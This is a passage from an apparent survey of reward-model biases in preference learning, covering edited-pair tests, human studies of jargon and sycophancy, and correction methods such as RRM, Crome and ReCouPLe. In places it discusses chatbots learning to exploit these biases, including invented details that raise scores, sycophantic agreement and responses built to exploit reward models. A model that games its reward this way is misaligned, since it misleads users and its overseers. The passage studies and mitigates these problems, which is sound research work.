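Edits can also test features that are too rare in the training data for a regression on that data to find. Wang and colleagues had a language model propose features that a leading reward model might favour, tested each with edited pairs, and then had the language model propose variations on the most promising ones. They counted a feature as a bias if the reward model preferred the version with it while Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as a proxy for human judgement, preferred the version without it. Of 17 candidate features, 10 met this criterion on new prompts.

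Oddly, the reward model often gave higher scores to text with triple spaces between the words. Details about events that never happened also raised the score, by 2.5 points on average, although Claude preferred the version with them in only 16% of pairs. Other effects depended on the prompt. Lists raised the score in how-to guides but had no clear effect in general. A chatbot may never learn to use triple spaces, because it would have to produce some by chance before training could reward them. Invented details are a more practical worry, since language models already produce them.

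Edits can also test explanations of individual scores. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o suggest why a reward model had scored one response above another. They tested each suggestion by adding the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. Only 35–38% of GPT-4o's suggestions passed both tests. Smaller models trained on the test results reached 38–48%. These tests use single rewrites, but requiring both guards against the simplest error, which is a rewriter that improves everything it touches. Such a rewriter would tend to raise the score in both tests, helping a suggestion pass the first but fail the second.

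### Showing the edited pairs to people

To measure the annotators as well, researchers have to show people the same pairs. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used double rewriting to make 100 pairs for each feature and collected three human judgements of every pair. Paid participants judged the first four features, and three of the researchers judged vagueness because it required knowledge of language research.

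They compared the majority votes with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the same collection of preference data. People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, and the reward models did so in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The reward models also preferred the vague version in about 61% of pairs, far more often than the researchers did. They chose the structured version about as often as people did, and the sycophantic version slightly less often. Three chatbots acting as judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

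Jargon is a good example of a surface correlate. In a sample of the reward models' training data, the response with jargon was preferred in 54.4% of pairs where only one response contained it. When jargon was the main difference between two responses, people chose the one without it in about four pairs out of five. Perhaps jargon had accompanied expertise in the training data, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon. But the two figures come from different people and prompts, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature makes annotators notice it more. Their jargon instruction also asked for text suited to technical readers, while the questions were ordinary ones from the public.

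On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. People also disagreed with one another, so this is probably not as bad as it sounds. The paper's agreement measure counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so three people flipping coins would average 75%, or a little less if they sometimes declared a tie. The human annotators averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. With people this divided, even a perfect reward model would often disagree with a majority of three. The overall shares, such as 33.7% against 60.1%, are better evidence.

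Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on new pairs in which the losing response had been rewritten to contain more of the unwanted feature. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the last column.

| Feature | Change in how often reward models prefer it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
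| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Retraining worked well for vagueness and jargon, and scores on a general benchmark barely changed. For the other three features, the change in disagreement could be due to chance. Before retraining, the reward models did not value structure or sycophancy more than people did, so there was no excess to remove. A developer who wants less sycophancy than people choose would need a measure of success other than agreement with people.

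### How much of the feature, and compared with what

Some features are easy to add without changing the text. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, participants asked a chatbot questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or random. Citations increased trust even when they were random, but participants who checked them trusted the answers less. This is similar to the passport example, except that participants reported their trust instead of choosing between responses.

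The effect of making a response more sycophantic seems to depend on how sycophantic it already is. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* compared only sycophantic responses with non-sycophantic ones. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared responses written at five levels, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Quality ratings rose from critical to neutral or affirmative responses, then fell at the two most sycophantic levels. An experiment that compared only the two extremes could miss this pattern.

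Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found something similar with about 400 people who discussed policy or worked on emails with a chatbot. A version instructed to put accuracy before agreement was far more accurate under pressure than the default (81.9% against 59.6%), but people found it less respectful and less satisfying. Two versions instructed to be sycophantic did no better than the default, which was already quite agreeable.

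Instructions like these change a chatbot's accuracy, bluntness and warmth at once. The participants may have disliked being contradicted or the tone of the contradiction. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary contradiction and tone independently.

### Varying several features at once

Social scientists do this with conjoint experiments. Respondents choose between two profiles, such as two candidates for office, and the researchers assign every attribute of each profile at random. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) traces the method's popularity in political science to a 2014 paper by Hainmueller and colleagues. In one large experiment, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 14,239 people each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI.

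For chatbot responses, a researcher might vary accuracy (correct, or with one planted error), length (100 or 250 words), tone (plain or warm) and links (none, working or broken). This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 versions of each response, and in each comparison an annotator sees two of them, chosen at random. Because the features vary independently, warm and plain responses have the same average length and accuracy, so comparing their win rates estimates the effect of warmth on annotators' choices. The design also includes every combination of features, which provides the overlap that ordinary preference data lack.

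The usual quantity is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines as the average change in a profile's probability of winning when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed. In symbols,

AMCE = Σ π(a) · [P(win | warm, a) − P(win | plain, a)],

where a is a combination of the other features and π(a) is how often the experiment shows it. The result therefore depends on the researcher's choice of π. Suppose warmth raises a response's chance of winning by 20 points if the response contains an error but by only 4 if it is correct. If half the responses are correct, the AMCE is 12 points. If 90% are correct, it is 5.6. Researchers should either match the proportions people will meet in practice or report the two effects separately, and the separate figures would be more interesting here.

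*MoCa* (2023) lists the assumptions behind the estimate: earlier comparisons do not influence later ones, the order of presentation does not matter, and the attributes are random. The last assumption is hard to meet with text. Researchers can vary a candidate's age and party separately in a table, but a language model asked for a warmer response may also write a longer one. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) addresses this problem in candidate biographies, where properties such as length can vary with the feature of interest. Its method adjusts for these properties statistically, although researchers do not observe them directly.

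Full conjoint experiments on chatbot responses are hard to find. The citation experiment varied two properties, number and relevance. The closest large-scale study is *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026), which used about 115,000 votes on Arena (formerly LMArena) to estimate what users value. Another model scored each response's accuracy from 0 to 10, and the study's statistical model included 13 style features.

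Accuracy mattered most, but mainly at the lower end of the scale. With everything else equal, a response that scored 7 for accuracy would beat one that scored 3 in 73% of comparisons, while a perfect response would beat a 7 in only 57%. A response one standard deviation longer would win 60% of comparisons. A table helped a response slightly on average, but an estimated 42% of users preferred responses without one.

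Arena randomises which *models* a user sees, not which features, so these estimates don't come from a conjoint experiment, though they look as if they do. Fradkin and colleagues control for lasting differences between models, but they cannot control for unmeasured differences between responses from the same model. If a model tends to use tables when it has understood the question well, the estimated effect of tables will include some of the effect of that understanding.

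### Features that cannot change alone

An edit meant to change one feature often makes a small change to another. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* mentions that cutting a response short may also remove the final full stop, which might affect a reward model's score. A better edit would fix that, but some features inherently depend on each other, so no edit could change one without the other.

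Reber and colleagues used one response that described what a degree in criminal justice and human services can do for a student. To make the sentiment negative, GPT-4o described what the degree *cannot* do. The score dropped from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the positive sentiment. Double rewriting cannot show whether the sentiment or the factual claim changed the score, because both rewrites reversed the two together. In other cases the feature makes no sense for the response. For example, GPT-4o turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one about folding them so that they are "annoyingly the same size".

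Completeness and length are the most important example for preference data. A response that covers five side effects of a drug will nearly always be longer than one that covers two. Reber and colleagues define the effect of a feature by comparing responses that are identical in every other respect, and there may be no such pair for completeness. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a different definition, which allows the edited feature to affect others. A more complete response can then be longer, and the extra length counts as part of the effect.

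Padding can partly separate the effect of length from the effect of added information. Suppose a short response with two side effects scores 1, the same response padded to twice the length scores 0.5, and an equally long response with all five side effects scores 3. The total effect of completeness is then 2 points, made up of −0.5 for the added length and +2.5 for replacing padding with information. This split is accurate only if the padding changes nothing but length. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples of a longer response, a plain sentence about exercise gains a mention of cortisol, advice to exercise for 30 minutes a day and a much stiffer style, so people who rejected it may not have been objecting to its length.

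## Training reward models on rewritten responses

Edited responses can also become training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on responses with added jargon or vagueness, features they had chosen in advance. Other researchers want to correct for features that nobody has listed. Their methods improve overlap by adding comparisons that the dataset lacks. Because no annotator has judged these new comparisons, the researchers also need a rule for labelling them.

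### Responses under the wrong prompt

The simplest method leaves the responses unchanged. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that both responses in an ordinary comparison address the prompt, so a reward model can do well without using the prompt at all. If the preferred response is longer in 80% of comparisons, a model that always picks the longer response will be right 80% of the time.

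They therefore mix responses from different prompts. For each comparison they draw two others at random, which gives six responses, and pair these up under the first prompt. The labels depend on where the responses came from:

- If both belong to the prompt, the original label stands.
- If only one belongs to it, that one wins, even if it lost its original comparison.
- If neither belongs to it, the pair is a tie.

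Six responses form 15 pairs. One is the original comparison, eight match one of the prompt's own two responses with one of the four outside responses, and six match two outside responses.

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the winning responses. If no other response contains the phrase, it appears only in winners in the original comparisons. In the eight mixed pairs, each side is equally likely to be a former winner or a former loser, so the phrase occurs in 5% of the responses on both sides. Across the original comparison and the mixed pairs, only about 56% of the phrase's occurrences are in winning responses. When the resulting reward model was used to pick the best of several responses, it chose responses with the phrase less often than an ordinary reward model did.

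Liu and colleagues state that the pairs they added remove the influence of such features on the label. However, the original comparisons stay in the training data, so the correlation only weakens. The researchers took a random half of the new pairs and kept those where an ordinary reward model's prediction was off by at least 0.2. This filter favours pairs where the phrase had skewed the prediction, so it probably strengthens the correction. The dataset grew from 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million.

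The method can only weaken features that are recognisable without the prompt. Agreement with a user's mistake depends on what the user wrote, so a sycophantic response fits its prompt and beats any response written for a different one.

On RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known correct winners, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers also trained language models on labels from each reward model and compared them on AlpacaEval 2, which can adjust win rates for length. The adjusted rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and the average response shrank from 2,416 characters to 1,723. Without the ties, the rate was still 51.7%, so most of the benefit came from the mixed pairs. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that comparing responses with random ones from other prompts is effective.

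### Penalties on named features

Another approach keeps the data unchanged and changes the training objective. *ODIN* (2024) splits the score into a quality part and a length part. The training objective rewards correlation with length in the length part and penalises it in the quality part, and reinforcement learning then uses only the quality part. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a penalty based on the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Developers can apply this penalty to any spurious factor they specify, such as length or sycophancy.

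Both methods need a list of suspects, and both can penalise a correct score, since thorough answers tend to be longer.

The evidence on ODIN is inconsistent. It raised the length-adjusted win rate from 33.5% to 48.3% in experiments by Liu and colleagues, but lowered it from 52.4% to 41.5% in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, which used different training data. The unadjusted rate in the latter paper also fell, from 77.7% to 38.5%. ODIN's penalty may suit one dataset but remove too much from another.

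### How Crome makes its comparisons

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* introduced the Crome method in June 2025. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, edit the features that should matter, so they don't need a list of irrelevant ones. The method has five steps.

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, reads a question and its two responses and names five attributes that matter for judging answers to it. For each attribute, it lists elements that would strengthen or weaken it.
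2. For each attribute, Gemini rewrites the losing response to be better and the winning response to be worse. The improved version gets a label saying that it beats the old loser, and the damaged version gets one saying that it loses to the old winner. This makes ten new comparisons.
3. The researchers attach pairs of responses, original or rewritten, to an unrelated question and label them as ties.
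4. A language model checks that each rewrite changed only the intended attribute. A filter then discards pairs on which an ordinary reward model is already close to the label. The dataset shrinks from about 21 times its original size to about 3.5 times.
5. The reward model trains on everything that remains, including the original comparisons.

For a reward model that scores one response at a time, the loss in the last step is

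L = Σ −log σ(r_w − r_l) + λ Σ ½[−log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ)],

where σ is the sigmoid function. The first sum is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty, where r_w and r_l are the scores of the winner and the loser. The second covers the ties, where Δ is the difference between the two scores, and λ sets its weight (the researchers used 1). A tie costs 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.13 if they differ by 2 in either direction, so training pulls them together. The printed formula has a minus sign before the second sum, which would push them apart, but the paper's text describes the version above.

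The main results come from a *pairwise* model, which reads both responses together and predicts the probability that the first is better. For a tie, the target is 50%.

### One answer in the pipeline

In the paper's worked example, a user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming. Both responses list greenhouse gases and changes in land use. The preferred response explains how each warms the planet, while the other leaves out most of the explanation and refers to a "Table 1" that doesn't exist.

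Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness, with importance scores from 0.3 for accuracy down to 0.1 for conciseness. The loss doesn't use these scores, so a change in conciseness counts as much as a change in accuracy.

Gemini made the losing response more accurate by adding that the gases trap heat and that darker surfaces absorb more sunlight, and it made the winning response less accurate by writing that the gases "make the sky brighter". Nine of the ten rewrites passed the check. The one that failed was meant to make the losing response more concise.

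The filter then drops pairs for which the ordinary reward model's prediction is already within 0.2 of the label. A pair drops out if the model gives the more accurate version a 90% chance of beating the old loser, but stays if the model gives it only a 70% chance. The same two responses can also form a tie under an unrelated question, such as one about standards for serial cables. If the model gives the more accurate version a 75% chance there, perhaps because it is longer, the tie stays in the training data as a correction.

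The check misses some errors. In one case, Gemini padded the winning response to make it less concise. The original said that cleared land reflects less sunlight. The padded version repeats this but then contradicts it by saying that, once the trees are gone, the sunlight "is reflected back". The check still passed the rewrite as a change in conciseness alone.

### The theorem, and why length does not fit it

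The first version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* includes a theorem about an idealised case. It assumes that:

- every attribute has only two values, +1 and −1
- the true reward depends only on the causal attributes, individually and in pairs
- the reward model may also use spurious attributes, individually and in pairs
- each edit flips one causal attribute and leaves the other causal attributes as they were
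- no spurious attribute is an effect of a causal one.

With one attribute of each kind, the reward is r = a · accuracy + b · politeness. An edit that flips accuracy from −1 to +1 and leaves politeness unchanged changes the score by 2a. If the edited response should score 6 points higher, a must be 3, but b can have any value. The theorem uses the weights with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that fit the data, so b is zero.

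With k causal attributes, ℓ spurious ones and m edited pairs, the distance between the learned weights and the true ones is, with high probability, at most

4√2 · T · (4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ) / m)),

where T is the total size of the true weights, leaving out the few largest. The number of spurious attributes appears only inside a logarithm. With five causal attributes, an increase from 100 spurious attributes to 10,000 would only double the number of edited pairs needed to keep the last term the same. This is the theorem's main attraction, because nobody knows how many spurious features text has.

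But the bound is uninformative when there are only five causal attributes. In the proof, "the few largest" means fewer than k/80 of the weights, so with k = 5 it means none. The bound is then at least 4.5 times the total size of the true weights, and a reward model with every weight set to zero would be closer to the true weights than that. Real training also has no rule for choosing the smallest weights, and it includes the original comparisons, in which politeness may well predict approval.

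The last assumption fails for length, because making an answer more complete usually makes it longer. If r = a · completeness + b · length, an edit that adds the missing information and raises both by 2 changes the score by 2a + 2b. Any a and b with the same sum fit that change equally well.

The researchers acknowledge that changing a causal attribute can also change spurious ones, and they added the ties for this reason. If a short answer and its longer, more complete version tie when paired with an unrelated question about serial cables, the model can't reward length alone there. But a neural network could satisfy every tie by learning to reward length only when a response is on topic. The paper comes close to saying this about bullet points, which it says the ties teach the model to reward "only if the content of the answer is relevant to the query". The length bias would then remain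 in on-topic responses, where it does harm. The edits that reduce conciseness are a more direct remedy, because the longer version loses in those pairs.

The version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 omits the theorem and lists formal guarantees as future work.

### Results on benchmarks

The researchers used about 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback to train pairwise reward models based on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model. The table shows the models' accuracy on RewardBench in percent, averaged over three training runs.

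| Reward model | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.22 | 97.90 | 63.64 | 77.48 | 85.88 |
| RRM | 82.54 | 97.12 | 71.05 | 74.70 | 87.27 |
| Crome | 87.84 | 97.54 | 72.30 | 87.14 | 94.39 |

Crome's average advantage over RRM is far larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.1 points for both methods. Training RRM on 50% more data did not improve its performance.

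RRM performed worse here than in its original paper. The average score rose by 1.3 points instead of 3.5, the safety score fell instead of rising, and a language model trained with RRM wrote slightly longer responses than one trained with the ordinary reward model. This may be because the dataset here was smaller and less varied than that of Liu and colleagues, which combined eight sources.

Chat-Hard contains trick questions and responses that differ only subtly, so it should be a good test of whether a reward model relies on surface features. Crome's results there are mixed. RRM scored higher than Crome when both used Gemma-2-9B-IT to score responses individually (69.15 against 65.83). With Qwen2.5-7B, RRM scored higher both in the pairwise setting (64.80 against 61.73) and with individual scores (59.65 against 58.66).

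The strongest evidence that Crome reduces reliance on length comes from 761 RewardBench comparisons in which the correct response is at least 100 tokens shorter. The ordinary model got 63.5% of these right, RRM 67.7% and Crome 83.2%. Crome's overall accuracy was even higher, so it had not simply learned to prefer short responses.

The researchers also rebuilt reWordBench, which alters RewardBench in ways meant to preserve the correct answer, for example by paraphrasing the text or adding spaces around punctuation. Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 alterations, by an average of 9.1 points. Four of the alterations wrap prompts in known jailbreaks, and on two of these Crome's gain was about 50 points. Without those four, the average gain is about 4 points. Crome did 31 points worse than RRM on one alteration, which appends the losing piece of code to the winning one and vice versa.

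Gains were smaller on RewardBench 2, the newer version of the benchmark, where Crome scored 63.6, RRM 62.0 and the ordinary model 58.0. Crome led clearly on factuality and safety but was the weakest of the three at maths and following precise instructions.

### Which parts of the method matter

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* reports tests of Crome that change one part of the method at a time. Without ties, Crome still beat RRM on RewardBench by 3.5 points, compared with 5.4 for the full method. The difference was concentrated in Chat-Hard, where the version without ties scored 7.0 points below RRM and the full version scored 0.7 above it.

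The researchers also tried making ties by paraphrasing a response or by rewriting the loser to match the winner's content. They report that every kind of tie improved on having none, but their figures don't support this. Paraphrases and matched rewrites raised the RewardBench average by 3.3 and 3.4 points over RRM, slightly less than the version without ties did. On reWordBench, matched rewrites did best, with a gain of 12.5 points, while the unrelated-question ties the researchers chose did worse than no ties at all (8.1 against 9.2). Ties are supposed to make the reward model robust to superficial changes, so it's odd that the chosen kind didn't help on the benchmark designed to measure this.

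The safety gain over RRM was 13.5 points without ties and 13.2 with them, so it came from the upgraded and damaged responses. A language model supplied the attributes and labels for those responses.

The choice of attributes also matters. Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced Gemini's lists with a fixed list of "spurious" attributes (emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice). Formatting and length are close to format and conciseness, which Gemini listed as causal in the global warming example, where the user had asked for a table. So a feature can be spurious for one question and causal for another, and Crome relies on Gemini to classify it correctly each time.

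When Gemini was replaced as the attribute writer by Gemma-3-27B-IT, a weaker open model, Crome's average RewardBench score fell to 85.15, which cut its lead over RRM by about half. On Chat-Hard, it scored below RRM (68.75 against 72.04).

### Selecting responses with the reward model

Another test used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. GPT-4 then compared Crome's picks with the ordinary reward model's. With four responses to choose from, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick 28% of the time and the ordinary model's 14% of the time, and the rest were ties. With 32 responses, the figures were 45% and 22%. Crome's results against RRM were almost identical.

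GPT-4, the judge, was instructed to focus on content over style, formatting, length and politeness, unless these affected clarity or usefulness. Its standard was therefore much the same as Crome's, and no people took part in the judging.

On WildGuardTest, a safety benchmark, the researchers measured how often the selected response complied with a harmful request.

| Number of responses | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
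|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

Crome did best in every row, with similar rates of refusing harmless requests. But compliance with harmful requests rose with the number of responses to select from for all three reward models, though more slowly with Crome.

*HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs, each setting a good response against one designed to exploit the reward model, and found severe failures on some of its 13 patterns. To fix them without retraining, it identifies directions in the model's internal activations that correspond to the exploits and removes them from the vector that computes the score. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) strengthens a wanted signal instead. It measures how well a response matches the intention of its prompt by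 predicting the prompt from the response, and adds this measure to the training loss. This raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench by 3.6%. Like RRM, the method helps against off-topic responses, but a sycophantic response may match the prompt's intention very well.

### Whether the reasons belong to the annotators

Crome's "causal attributes" are the ones that Gemini judges relevant to quality, and they may not have affected the annotators' choices. The prompt used to identify them includes both responses but not which one won, and it is about what is needed "to rate an answer", not the reasons for anyone's choice. The preference label therefore has no stated role in deciding which attributes matter. The labels on the edited responses don't come from annotators either, because an upgraded response is the winner by definition.

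Gemini supplies normative reasons, in the earlier sense, but the training treats them as if they explained the annotators' choices. Suppose annotators chose a set of passport instructions because it included an invented link. Gemini would probably list accuracy and clarity, and Crome would train the reward model to score both highly. This might well produce a better reward model, but it wouldn't reveal that the link had swayed anyone. The method can also override a legitimate taste. If a parent chose the longer bedtime story and Gemini listed conciseness, the edited pairs would teach the reward model to favor a more concise story than the parent wanted.

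The paper describes UltraFeedback, the dataset in its main experiments, as human preference data, but the labels come from GPT-4's ratings, so even the original labels aren't evidence of human reasons. The experiments therefore combine GPT-4's judgements with another model's account of what good judgement requires.

Accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons is consistent with this objection. Crome predicted 74.0% of the original labels, slightly fewer than the ordinary model (74.6%) and RRM (75.2%). A reward model could lose accuracy on these labels because it stopped relying on surface correlates or because it learned Gemini's standards in place of the annotator's, and this test can't distinguish between the two.

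The researchers reply that Crome does more than copy its teacher. Gemini averaged 84.96 on RewardBench when it judged the responses directly, while the reward model trained on its attributes and edits averaged 87.90. With Gemma-3-27B-IT as the teacher, the figures were 82.96 and 85.20. A reward model that only imitated its teacher should not outscore it, so the editing and the original labels must add something.

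This is good evidence that the student did not merely copy its teacher, but it has limits. Gemini judged without a list of attributes and might have done better with one. Crome's largest gain over RRM was in safety, where it barely outscored Gemini (86.96 against 86.28), so much of that gain could come from Gemini's knowledge of what is unsafe. A higher RewardBench score also shows that the reward model agrees more often with the answers the benchmark marks as correct. It doesn't show that the model prefers responses for the same reasons as the annotators.

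A better defence of Crome is that developers may not want the annotators' reasons, which can include flattery and invented links. Unlike an ordinary reward model, Crome at least puts its chosen reasons into words, so a developer can read that Gemini counted format as a reason in the global warming example and object if that seems wrong.

Developers who care what annotators think could show them a sample of the edited pairs without labels. If the annotators prefer the upgraded version about as often as Crome labels it better, the imposed reasons also influence the annotators' preferences. Where the annotators disagree with the labels, the developer would have to decide which to train on.

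## Adding written reasons to preference labels

In Crome, a reward model is trained on pairs edited to reflect what Gemini identifies as important, but annotators aren't asked why they made their choices. In the robot arm example, an annotator's reason, "because it's larger", indicates that the choice was about size rather than colour, without requiring a new comparison. People don't always know why they chose something, and even an accurate reason helps only if the training method uses it well.

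Annotators can give a reason by picking a feature from a list, comparing the two responses feature by feature, or explaining the choice in their own words. A model that is shown which response won can also write the explanation for them.

### Picking a feature from a list

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) showed participants a simulated car driving in two different ways. Participants chose the one they preferred, then picked the feature most responsible for their choice from a list of seven, which included speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane.

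Learning from such answers requires an assumption about how people give them. Basu and colleagues assumed that

P(naming feature f) = e^(β · w_f · |d_f|) / Σ e^(β · w_j · |d_j|),

where w_f is how much the person values the feature, d_f is the difference between the two options on it, β is how reliably people answer, and the sum runs over all the features.

Suppose two annotators compare the large red box with the small blue one. The first gives size a weight of 2.5 and red a weight of 0.5, and the second has these weights reversed. Both pick the large red box 95% of the time, so we can't tell them apart by their labels. But with β = 1, the first annotator names size as the reason 88% of the time and the second 12%. One stated reason changes the odds between the two explanations by a factor of about seven.

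Ten students then answered 20 questions with the feature query and 20 without it, and the researchers learned a separate reward from each set. In new traffic situations, the students preferred the driving based on the feature-query answers 74% of the time. A small pilot study also suggested that people compare more reliably when they have to name a feature. For two options whose rewards differ by 0.5, the pilot's estimates imply that people pick the better one 94% of the time with the feature query and 69% without it. However, the algorithm had chosen pairs that differed in only a few features, and such pairs are easier to judge.

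The main weakness is that somebody has to write the list, and they would probably leave out an unwanted cause such as the invented link.

### Treating silence as information

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked more questions about each pair. In their main task, participants chose between two mushrooms that varied in six features, such as colour, smell and weight, and then said which colour, smell and so on they preferred. The training loss gave equal weight to a Bradley-Terry loss on the whole mushrooms and one on the separate features.

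Peng and colleagues also used what participants left out of their explanations. People tend to mention what mattered to their choice, so the researchers treated every unmentioned feature as irrelevant and swapped its values between the two options, keeping the label. If the robot arm's annotator prefers the large red box to the small blue one and mentions only size, swapping the colours produces a new comparison in which a large blue box beats a small red one. The original data lacked this comparison. With five unmentioned features, one explained choice can produce 31 new comparisons, because each feature can be swapped or left alone and only one of the 32 combinations is the original.

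But people may leave out features that matter a little. Suppose the feature they mention is worth 2 points and three others are worth 1 point each, all in the winner's favour, so the winner leads by 5 points. Swapping the three unmentioned features leaves it 1 point behind, but the new comparison still has it labelled as the winner.

In simulations, the method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than labels alone did, especially when only a few features mattered. A study in which 36 people chose between mushrooms gave similar results. However, the researchers had given participants a formula for scoring the mushrooms, so the study didn't test whether people can identify the features behind their own preferences. Participants who compared every feature found the task harder than those who only chose a mushroom, but participants who compared every feature and also wrote a description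 did not. With 12 people in each group, this odd result may be due to chance.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that swapping is harder with text, because there is no simple way to exchange, say, the toxicity of two responses. A reason can also be added directly to the training loss, without changing the responses.

### How ReCouPLe splits the reward

Hwang and colleagues, who supplied the box example, do this with a method called ReCouPLe, which uses reasons written in ordinary language to restrict which part of the reward may explain the label.

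A fixed language encoder turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. A second network, the only part that is trained, turns a recording of the robot's movements into a vector φ. The reward is the inner product φ·θ, which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results.

The method then splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

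φ∥ = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ, which add up to r. Three losses shape the two parts:

- The *reason loss* is the Bradley-Terry loss with r∥ in place of the whole reward. The reason-aligned part has to predict the choice by itself.
- The *consistency loss* stops r⊥ from explaining the choice. It has two variants.
- The *ratio loss* is max(0, |r∥| / (|r∥| + |r⊥|) − α). It penalises the model if the reason-aligned part makes up more than a share α of the total, so that r⊥ doesn't disappear.

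The variants differ in how strict they are. ReCouPLe-EC (for "equality constraint") penalizes any difference in the remaining reward with the term (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))². ReCouPLe-IC (for "inequality constraint") only encourages the reason-aligned difference to be larger than the remaining one. Its loss is −log sigmoid(Δ∥ − Δ⊥) plus the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the whole reward, where Δ∥ and Δ⊥ are the winner's margins over the loser in the reason-aligned and remaining rewards.

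After training, the reward model needs only the movements and the task, so nobody has to supply reasons when it is in use.

### The boxes in two dimensions

Let θ = (1, 1) and ψ = (1, 0), where ψ stands for "because it's larger". Then r∥ is the first entry of φ and r⊥ is the second. Suppose that the first entry depends only on a box's size and the second only on its colour. The table compares what three kinds of training might produce.

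| Training | φ for large red | φ for small blue | Δ∥ | Δ⊥ | P(large blue beats small red) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | (1, 3) | (0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0.12 |
| Reason as an extra target | (4, 3) | (0, 0) | 4 | 3 | 0.73 |
| ReCouPLe-EC | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 0.98 |

All three models predict the training label with probability at least 0.98. The first relies mostly on colour. When the colours swap, the large box, now blue, becomes (1, 0) and scores 1, while the small box, now red, becomes (0, 3) and scores 3.

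The second model has learned that size predicts the label, as the reason requires, but nothing has stopped it from also relying on colour. The equality constraint gives it a penalty of 3² = 9 for this. The third model's penalty is zero because the second entry is the same for both boxes. That entry can still hold information about how well the robot did the task, as long as it doesn't favour either box.

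ReCouPLe-IC penalizes the second model's split less, with a loss of only 0.31, because sigmoid(4 − 3) is 0.73 and −ln(0.73) is 0.31. Hwang and colleagues recommend this variant when the options differ in many legitimate ways, and the stricter one when a few reasons explain most choices.

### What connects the reason to the feature

This algebra doesn't force the first entry to represent size. A network that put a 4 there for every *red* box would fit the training data equally well and fail as soon as the colours changed. The language encoder can't prevent this, because it never receives the robot's movements.

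Training on several tasks made it possible to separate size from colour in the experiments. In each of four simulated tasks, a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and the written reason was always that the cube was larger. The larger cube was always red in Pick and Pull but always blue in Place and Push. A network that represented redness along the reason's direction would be right about Pick and wrong about Place. The combined data therefore included larger cubes of both colours, and the shared reason encouraged the reward model to use that variation. The model could still have recognised each task from the scene and learned a separate colour rule for it.

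The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct cube in the Pick task after the colours were swapped. The "simple use of reasons" adds a loss that makes the reason's direction predict the label but does not constrain the rest of the reward.

| Reward model | Object data, two tasks | Camera images, two tasks | Camera images, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, trained on Pick alone | 0.540 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
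| Labels only, trained on all the tasks | 0.600 | 0.167 | 0.533 |
| Simple use of reasons | 0.620 | 0.290 | 0.807 |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 0.820 | 0.707 | 0.960 |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 0.633 | 0.433 | 0.960 |

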